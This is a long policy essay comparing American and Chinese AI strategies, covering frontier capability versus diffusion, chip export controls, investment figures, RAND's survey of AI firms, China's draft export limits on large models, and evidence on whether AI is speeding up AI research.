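# Better models or wider use: what gives a country an advantage in AI, how the United States and China answer, and how far the answers depend on chips

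## The two views and the terms needed to compare them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard it as a source of national power. Analysts often sum up the difference by saying that the United States bets on having the strongest AI models, while China bets on putting AI to the widest use.

According to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study from JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics, Washington expects the most capable models to bring a strategic advantage that no rival can overcome, while Beijing expects adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems to count for more in the end. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a US House committee much the same in April. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want AI to speed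 up manufacturing, health care, education and government services, rather than aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

Many others hold some form of this view. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Richard Gray and Michael Gary name former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, among them. Gray and Gary think the contrast captures a real difference in direction but hides harder questions, such as how well each country can absorb the technology. Examining those questions requires a few technical terms.

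### Models and the chips that run them

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which set the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. Training is the computation that produces the model by processing large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users. Answering a chatbot question requires some inference, and an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself in many steps) requires far more.

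Roughly speaking, training creates capability and inference spreads it, though this is less true than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the moment of use. Post-training is a further round of training that follows the first pass over a mass of general data. The extra computation lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, so a country short of chips for inference loses some capability as well as some reach. Within training, developers have moved much of their computing from the first pass to post-training. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Post-training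 took about 5% of their combined computing capacity in early 2024 and was on course for 55% by late 2026, while the first pass fell from 67% to 7%.

Compute is the usual word for that capacity. Nearly all of it comes from a few kinds of chip, because nearly all the arithmetic in a model is multiplication of large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly. Graphics processing units, first designed for video games, and a few other specialised chips do thousands of multiplications at once. The chip also has to fetch the model's weights quickly, so makers put stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, beside the processor. How quickly a large model runs often depends more on this memory than on the speed of the arithmetic.

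Very few companies can produce such hardware. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and Huawei and Cambricon design the main Chinese alternatives. The machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light, come only from the Netherlands. This concentration makes export controls possible. These rules forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it, and the American ones cover both AI chips and the machines that make them.

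Chips vary widely in computing performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same performance. The conversion ignores differences in memory, so it can mislead about inference. The United States has much more compute than China. Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, puts American companies' share of the world's total at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' at around 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. The careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts the ratio at about sixteen to one.

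### The best model and the use of models

Model capability means what a model can do, as measured by tests or by the length and difficulty of the work it completes. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and it can lose that status within weeks. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). About a month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. Part of the change came from Artificial Analysis revising the index in the meantime.

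As of December 2026, the leading public models are American, and common estimates put the best Chinese ones six to nine months behind. Chinese models lead among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt them. On Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said that using a closed model is like going to a restaurant, while an open one comes with the recipe. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while most leading American ones only sell access to theirs.

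Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest current case. Moonshot published its weights in early November, and it then ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions. But running it takes a lot of hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill eighteen of them. A hospital or a small factory can download the model for free but may not have the hardware to run it.

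Chinese developers have also learned directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributed the ones it found to Chinese laboratories. Chan thinks distillation accounts for only part of China's progress, since Chinese researchers have published innovations of their own.

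Application means putting AI to work in firms, government, armed forces and products. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, measured by how many use it and how intensively. A country can be strong in models and middling in diffusion. The Scaffold's *24th place* reports figures Microsoft released in January 2026, in which the United States ranked 24th, with 28.3% of working-age Americans using generative AI tools. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64% and Singapore second with 60.9%, though neither is known for frontier research. Users also need not rely on their own country's models. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that use counts as American adoption in a survey.

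### Three claims in one sentence

People who repeat the contrast between the two countries usually make three claims at once, about what gives a country an advantage, what each country is trying to do, and why it is trying to do that. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

What gives a country an advantage is a theoretical question, and history and economics bear on it more than either government's announcements. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is the best-known defender of the case for wide use. In an interview for Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues from the record of Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on a country's ability to spread them through its economy. The argument applies to AI if AI is a general-purpose technology,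 one that is useful in most sectors, like electricity, and improves as it spreads.

Others put more weight on the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, partly for safety, because a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. This argument works only if falling behind at the frontier would be dangerous. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) takes a position in between. It calls leading at the frontier "essential but insufficient" because discoveries soon reach rivals, and argues that Washington has to turn each discovery into working capabilities in the short time before rivals get it.

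The claim about aims is easier to check, but the answer depends on whose aims are meant. In the United States, private companies do most of the spending, and several of them exist to build AGI. In China, the government steers more. Its main programme for applying AI across the economy and society is AI Plus, set out in August 2025. Yet some Chinese executives do talk about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. When the two countries' aims are contrasted, "China" therefore usually means Chinese policymakers, and "the United States" usually means a few companies that the government supports.

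A country's plans for AI are also distinct from what it has achieved. Qian argues that many American beliefs about Chinese strength in AI come from reading a central policy document as a description of what has happened. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in October that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. A *Foreign Affairs* article the next month, as summarised by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, argued instead that China has the more ambitious plan for adoption but the United States is ahead in actual adoption.

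Even the analysts who contrast the two countries' approaches are cautious about what causes the difference. Chan attributes China's emphasis on wider use to both necessity and policy. With American export controls and much less money, Chinese companies can hardly compete on computing power. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing has also deliberately steered the industry towards adoption, factories and robots.

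If chip scarcity is the main reason for the contrast between the two countries' approaches, Chinese companies with more chips would probably train bigger models and compete at the frontier, and the contrast would fade. If policy is the main reason, more chips would go largely into applications, and the contrast would persist or sharpen. The essay *America and China*, in The Freedom Frequency, treats compute as the one giant constraint on China and suggests that without that constraint the country would hold almost every other advantage. This prediction is much stronger than any that would follow from a difference in policy preference alone.

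### Advantage in what

"Advantage" is a vague word that can mean economic, military or geopolitical advantage, and there is no obvious reason why one strategy should be best for all three. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 treats them as a single prize. According to the introduction to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan's premise is that the country that dominates AI will gain overwhelming advantages of all three kinds together.

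Economic growth depends on how much more a whole workforce can produce, so a highly capable model adds little to growth if few firms use it. That seems to favour diffusion, at least until models become good enough to speed up research in a way weaker ones cannot.

Military strength may work differently, because a few specialists with a better tool for finding flaws in software could do serious damage before anyone else has the tool. A lead of a few months would then be worth having. Chan is generally sceptical about the race to AGI but thinks the United States should keep its edge in cyber capabilities, and that it would be bad for China to have a model like Anthropic's Mythos first, because China could then try it out on American defences. Other military uses, such as logistics or fielding thousands of drones, look more like the economic case.

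Influence abroad depends on what people in other countries choose, or can afford, to build on. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers who choose models on practical grounds of cost, access and control over their own work. A cheap open-weight model a few months behind the frontier may suit them better than the best closed one. Edelman described European officials who worry that Washington could cut their companies off from American models, but also that relying on Chinese infrastructure would harm their security.

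## What the two governments say and pay for

The American and Chinese governments' published plans look more alike than the contrast usually drawn from them suggests. Both governments want the best models, wide use at home, and foreign customers who build on their technology. They differ more in their methods. Beijing sets targets with deadlines for the use of AI and Washington does not, and in the United States private companies provide most of the money.

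### China's plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These goals were about leading at the frontier, but the economic targets were mostly about use. By 2030 the State Council wanted an AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by an American research organisation, describes Beijing's aims as a $100 billion industry that creates more than $1 trillion of additional value elsewhere. In both sets of figures, Beijing expected roughly ten times as much from other industries' use of AI as from the AI industry itself.

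Xi Jinping's most quoted remarks on application come from an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top leadership bodies. Xi wanted China to be self-reliant in AI and to put application first, and counted plentiful data, a complete set of industries and a huge market among the country's strengths. Xi also told officials to face up to the gaps and concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. RAND fairly quotes the remarks about self-reliance, and writers who want to show that China cares about diffusion tend to quote, also fairly, the ones about application.

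The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025, which are instructions to ministries and local governments, are the best evidence that Beijing puts use first. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to enter a new stage as an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

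The American plan has no numbers like these. But the opinions do not define the penetration rate, so officials have a lot of room in deciding whether they have reached it. A phone with a built-in assistant might count for as much as a factory that has reorganised its work around AI. The State Council also asks in the opinions for stronger basic models, better coordination of computing power and a thriving open-source community.

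Translation causes some confusion about China's aims. Chinese officials write about 通用人工智能, which many English versions translate as AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) instead describes the Chinese idea as "general AI", meaning systems with broad abilities that serve development goals such as factory productivity, rather than systems that rival the human mind. If the commission is right, the phrase in a Chinese plan is weak evidence of a race to AGI. But the two ideas differ mainly in purpose, and a system with broad abilities needs a very capable model whatever its owners want it for.

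The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has the same mixture. In its recommendations for the plan, the party leadership called for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI. Chan (2026), in the April testimony to the House committee, said that embodied AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines) is a major priority in the plan, and pointed to the plan's call for "extraordinary measures" against export controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors. Better chips would help with frontier training as much as with factory robots.

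By July 2026 Xi was also talking about diffusion abroad. In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he promised to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of practitioners in the developing world. Tan (2026) reports in *China wants the world to use its AI* that nearly 30 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the conference, and that China released an action plan for promoting its open-source models overseas. Tan sees commercial reasons for this too, since foreign users of Chinese models may later buy Chinese chips and cloud services.

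### The American plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and its opening pages present global technological dominance as a matter of national security, which fits the usual contrast with China. Later in the plan, however, the administration makes an argument that would also fit in AI Plus, that the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the models or tools available.

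The plan's remedies include regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI tools under looser rules, and joint work on standards in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. Under the plan, federal agencies would also give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. The plan sets no date by which a given share of firms or people should be using AI.

The two governments now hold similar positions on open models. The U.S. administration wants the country to have leading open models, partly because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. It leaves the decision to publish weights to each developer. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) observe in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that both countries' action plans call for open models, and they treat this as a shift by the United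 States.

So far the shift has produced little. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that the United States still lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and made building one its top recommendation. The committee also described China's open releases as a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. The state does encourage open releases, but the committee probably gives Beijing too much of the credit, because they are also a sensible way for a company that trails the frontier to win users who would otherwise pay for a better closed model.

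The administration's export policy promotes diffusion among allies but restricts rivals. It wants to sell allies a full package of chips, models, software, applications and standards, while enforcing chip controls against rivals more strictly. Later federal documents do not change this approach much. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to build an AI platform for scientific research on federal data. This is also a way of applying AI, though one close to the frontier. In August 2026 the US government released a national security strategy for science and technology, as 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen, reported that month.

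### Who pays

The two countries' spending differs far more than their plans do. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). These figures exclude the largest technology companies' spending on data centres and equipment. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year.

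Chinese state money is substantial, but the best-known sums are smaller than they look. RAND describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, about as much as the four American companies plan to spend every five days. Chan mentions a $138 billion national venture capital fund, with embodied AI as a key target. Beijing intends that fund to run for 20 years and to cover other advanced industries too, an average of about $7 billion a year for all of them.

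Much of the remaining support does not appear as investment. RAND's list includes vouchers that subsidise companies' computing, state-backed laboratories, incentives for skilled workers, and local government purchases of drones and smart-city systems. Beijing is also building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres. RAND's researchers expected these policies to speed up Chinese AI, but thought some were wasteful, for example in how chips are distributed to companies.

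There are several reasons not to take the 23-to-one ratio literally. The investment figure counts money that outside investors put into private companies, so it misses what Alibaba or Microsoft spends on AI from its own revenue. It also captures Chinese state funds poorly, and these are hard to add afterwards because their announced sizes are multi-year targets that often include private partners' money. An analyst may also count the same yuan twice when a national fund invests through a local one. The American companies' capital spending includes data centres abroad and equipment for ordinary cloud customers. The same sum also buys different things in the two countries, because engineers and construction cost less in China but Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

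Such corrections would probably narrow the gap without closing it. If Beijing had spent the entire $138 billion fund on AI in 2025, and none of that money was already in Stanford's figure, China's total would have been about $150 billion. That is roughly half of American private investment, before counting any of the four companies' capital spending.

The American government contributes relatively little of this money. It mostly offers companies faster permits for data centres and power plants, access to federal land and protection through export controls. Investors and executives therefore decide on the heavy spending at the frontier, with Washington's support.

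The Chinese government does more, but it does not run the industry either. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examined more than 6,000 records from the registry in which Chinese developers must file AI models before offering them to the public. It found that private companies rather than the state drove development, that leading developers were working on specialised models instead of all scaling up general ones, and that local governments competed to attract them with money. The registry covers only AI that the public can use, so the study provides little evidence about systems inside state-owned companies. The 2017 plan had asked for help from non-state actors as well as state ones, as Luong (2024) pointed out in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, and that part of the plan seems to have worked.

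### What the companies build

In August 2026 RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, a study that avoids both government plans and the few famous laboratories. The researchers write in the introduction that official plans may not reflect what companies do (reproduced in CTB with Zhou Zhou, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, 2026).

HK01's *美國蘭德智庫細查逾1000家中美AI公司 發現中美AI的「真正差異」*, an article on a Hong Kong news site, explains RAND's method. The researchers began with 26,629 companies that had hired machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared in model rankings. They kept only for-profit companies headquartered in the United States or China that trained or developed their own models. A language model screened the companies, with instructions to reject any company if its own reasoning contained words such as "possibly" or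 "seems". That left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies, which AI then classified along nine dimensions.

In both countries, 19% of companies developed foundation models (large general models that others can build on). Most of the rest sell products for particular tasks, and the two countries differ within this group.

| Share of AI developers in RAND's sample | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
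| Develop foundation models | 19% | 19% |
| Make only software | 61% | 26% |
| Work on humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |
| Work on autonomous driving | 7% | 14% |
| Serve manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Serve transport | 15% | 26% |
| Serve energy | 6% | 12% |
| Serve health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
| Serve scientific research | 10% | 5% |
| Serve cybersecurity | 7% | 3% |

In each country, 19% of the companies use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. American companies mostly use it to improve language models' answers, while Chinese companies mostly use it to teach robots to walk, to steer cars and to adjust production lines.

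The company data are much stronger evidence that the two countries apply AI differently than that they differ in how many companies work on models. American companies also apply AI, but mainly to office work, medicine and research, while Chinese companies more often apply it to physical things. The common description of one country building models and the other using them leaves out this difference.

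The data have serious limits, however. Each company counts once, so OpenAI weighs as much as a small maker of inspection cameras, and the equal shares of foundation-model developers do not show how much those developers spend. The researchers could not determine the model architecture of 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones. The study probably misses some industrial AI in China, because it relied mainly on sources in English and many Chinese developers are part of power companies, banks and telecoms operators that publish little about their work. It may also favour Chinese companies that sell abroad, many of which make robots, so it is hard to tell which way the overall error runs. People checked a sample of only 25 companies by hand.

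The study also helps explain the gap in private investment. About 57% of the Chinese developers belong to a larger group whose main business is not AI, compared with 29% of the American ones, and 34% are listed on a stock exchange, compared with 14%. A car maker that pays for its own AI team does not need venture capital, so its spending would not show up in the investment figures.

Similar shares of companies had also released an open model, about 15% of the American ones and 17% of the Chinese ones. But the Chinese companies that had done so include most of the country's strongest developers. RAND looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Six of the nine developers with the most traffic on 30 April 2026 were Chinese, and all six had opened their flagship models. The three American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, kept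 their flagship models closed, though Google and OpenAI had published the weights of smaller ones.

### China's draft limits on its strongest models

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal fits poorly with a policy of pure diffusion. The international law firm Akin goes through the list in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Some items are clearly about security, such as software that writes malicious code and evades detection, which companies could not export at all. More surprisingly, others concern ordinary large models.

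A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these thresholds with existing models. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. The parameter threshold matters more because four models had already reached it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they often build models with very many parameters and activate only a small part of them for each piece of text. Such models can reach the parameter threshold while staying well below the training threshold.

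More models will soon exceed the parameter threshold. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten condition is the vaguest because the ministries name no ranking body and include the volume of use among the possible measures. A cheap, popular model could therefore qualify without being especially capable.

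The proposed controls have generous exceptions. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces answers in which the commerce ministry said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less on filing. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, but running such a model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export. Members of the new cooperation organisation would get easier treatment.

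As written, the rules most restrict a foreign company that wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers. But even an automatic licence gives the government a record of each release and a step at which it could later refuse permission. An interim rule, in force since 16 October, already makes exporters register any technology on the draft list. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

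Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the parameter threshold, after the registration rule took effect. The draft had evidently not stopped open releases of top Chinese models. This is only weak evidence about the final rules, since companies have a reason to publish large models before those rules arrive.

The ministry gives safety, control and the prevention of misuse as its reasons. ChinaTalk interprets the limits on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, and notes that in recent years Beijing has used the catalogue for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. Both motives are plausible, and both suggest that Beijing sees its best models as assets worth protecting.

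Tan also recounts that Chinese regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and others over the summer to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Beijing also made Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, according to Tan. From 29 December, Chinese companies will need licences to export certain advanced robots, their joints and the software that trains and runs them, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026).

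In June 2026 the US Commerce Department similarly asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. It later lifted the restrictions, as KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports. Both governments want foreigners to use their countries' AI but worry about access to the strongest models.

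### What remains of the contrast

*China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey comparing Chinese and American policies, says the two countries have similar ambitions but pursue them differently. The documents support this. Beijing gives more attention to the use of AI, sets numerical targets for it and favours factories, vehicles and robots, and RAND's data suggest that Chinese companies do work more in those fields. There is little support for the stronger claim that Beijing has settled for second place in models because it thinks wider use matters more. A government with that view would have less reason to call for extraordinary measures on chips or to require export licences for its largest models.

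The American emphasis on better models depends more on companies than on policy. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spent less on frontier models, little in the Action Plan would make up for it, and the plan's argument about slow adoption would look like its more important part.

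## How a lead in model capability could become national power

Anthropic, one of those companies, makes the fullest public argument for putting the frontier first in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. The paper describes two possible states of the competition with China in 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing.

The argument, in outline, is that a better model can do some work that weaker models cannot do at all. Part of that work is AI research, so the country with the best model would also improve its models fastest, and its lead would grow. While the lead lasted, the country could find flaws in software, develop new chips and materials, and sell products that its rivals could not match. It would then have more money, talent and allies for the next round of competition.

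### The argument from a growing lead

Anthropic's main example of a model that can do work weaker models could not is Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Like Chan, Anthropic thinks it would have been dangerous if China had been the first to have such a model.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives some support to the idea that abilities arrive in jumps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once scores had fallen below 0.8, and that this was not at all clear beforehand. If so, a company that is slightly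 ahead may for some months have an ability that its rivals lack. But the company cannot know in advance which ability it will be, so a government would find it hard to plan around the lead.

Anthropic expects the lead to grow because laboratories need compute to run the experiments that find better methods, and each better method then gets more out of the compute they have. Models that do research themselves would strengthen the effect. Anthropic therefore doubts that Chinese laboratories can make up for scarce chips by ingenuity alone.

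In the outcome that Anthropic fears, Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones, but Beijing gains because Chinese firms and agencies adopt AI quickly and many foreign customers choose cheap models that are good enough. So even Anthropic, which advocates leading in model capability, thinks a lead of a few months might be worth little, and the paper is in effect an argument for a long lead.

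Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants a long lead because it would give democracies room to slow AI development. Amodei thinks companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's view, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. But if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would overtake them and "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*), for example with AI-driven drones.

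These two uses of a lead conflict, because each month American companies spend on caution gives their rivals time to close the gap.

Older and blunter versions of the argument are common. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown in September.

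Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. It sells some of the leading models, and both documents call for tighter US chip controls and action against distillation, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did two months later. This interest does not make the argument wrong, and Amodei also asks for rules that would bind Anthropic. But the paper and the essay come from the same company, so their agreement adds little to the case.

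### What a lead measured in months is worth

People usually state the gap between the two countries in months, but the same number of months can mean a small or a large difference in capability. The evaluation group METR measures models by the longest software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's results as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The length doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and roughly every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

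If one country's best model stays a fixed number of months ahead of another's, and the length of the longest task each can do doubles at the same rate, the ratio between those lengths is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

| Length of the lead | Task length doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
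| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

On this measure, a six-month lead at the recent pace is therefore as large as a one-year lead at the earlier pace. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, a six-month lead would hardly matter.

The recent pace is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. The ability to do longer tasks also doesn't necessarily bring more power. If an office needs work that takes a person 20 minutes, both countries' models can do it, so the lead adds nothing. A lead matters most for work that only the stronger model can do, such as a long search for a hidden flaw in an operating system.

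### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The table assumes that both countries progress equally fast, but Anthropic's argument requires the leader to speed up more than the follower does.

The best evidence of a speed-up is an investigation by METR inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models.) METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own work on AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The finding is more credible because METR's staff had not expected a large effect.

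The finding depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis in the published version.

Anthropic's figures on its output are less informative. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI writes 80% of the company's code. The increase in code may overstate the increase in progress, since people might not have bothered to write much of it before.

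OpenAI's perplexity scores also improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki expects that AI research could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first pass over general data, as soon as 2027. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in which OpenAI credits the 2026 improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that perplexity does not capture anything that happens after pretraining. It differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, for example, although the later model was far more capable.

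The most direct evidence on the other side comes from data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work, which Ramez Naam analysed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

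Naam had little data from Anthropic, which publishes less, so the two sets of findings mostly concern different companies. They also measure different things, since models could double the speed at which a laboratory improves its models and still need a lot of human help with long tasks. It seems likely that AI is speeding up research in at least one American company, though nobody knows well by how much.

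Whether this widens the gap with China depends on how much of the speed-up Chinese laboratories share. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one and the two have been moving at the same speed. If the American laboratory doubles its speed and the Chinese one does not change, the Chinese laboratory will be 18 months behind after a year, meaning it will need another 18 months to reach the level the American one has by then. That is in the middle of Anthropic's range. If the American speed-up is only 1.3 times, at the low end of METR's range, the gap after a year will be just under ten months. If the American speed doubles but the Chinese speed rises by half, the gap will be eight months.

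The last case is quite plausible, because Chinese engineers also use AI to write code and run experiments. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models as research tools. Anthropic's target therefore depends both on being first and on denying rivals those tools and the chips to run their own.

### Whether the race has an end

Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, rejects the idea that the AI competition has one finish line and one victor, and argues that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership. According to the essay's subtitle, neither can achieve true dominance. Alvin Graylin makes a similar case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Graylin expects AGI, however one defines it, to be a fast-changing set of technologies that competitors will copy, rather than a weapon that one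 country finishes first and keeps. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to talk of winning the AI future, which includes getting companies and workers to use the technology.

Anthropic agrees with its critics that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage instead. The objection is therefore stronger against politicians who talk of winning once and for all than against the argument from a growing lead, which depends on the lead lasting but not on the contest ending.

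Graylin doubts that a lead in model capability will become national power. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and even that was longer than the lead Anthropic is aiming for. One possible reply is that a better model may help design its successor, whereas a bomb does not help design the next one. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful if AI does little to speed up AI research, but the evidence so far suggests that AI does speed it up somewhat.

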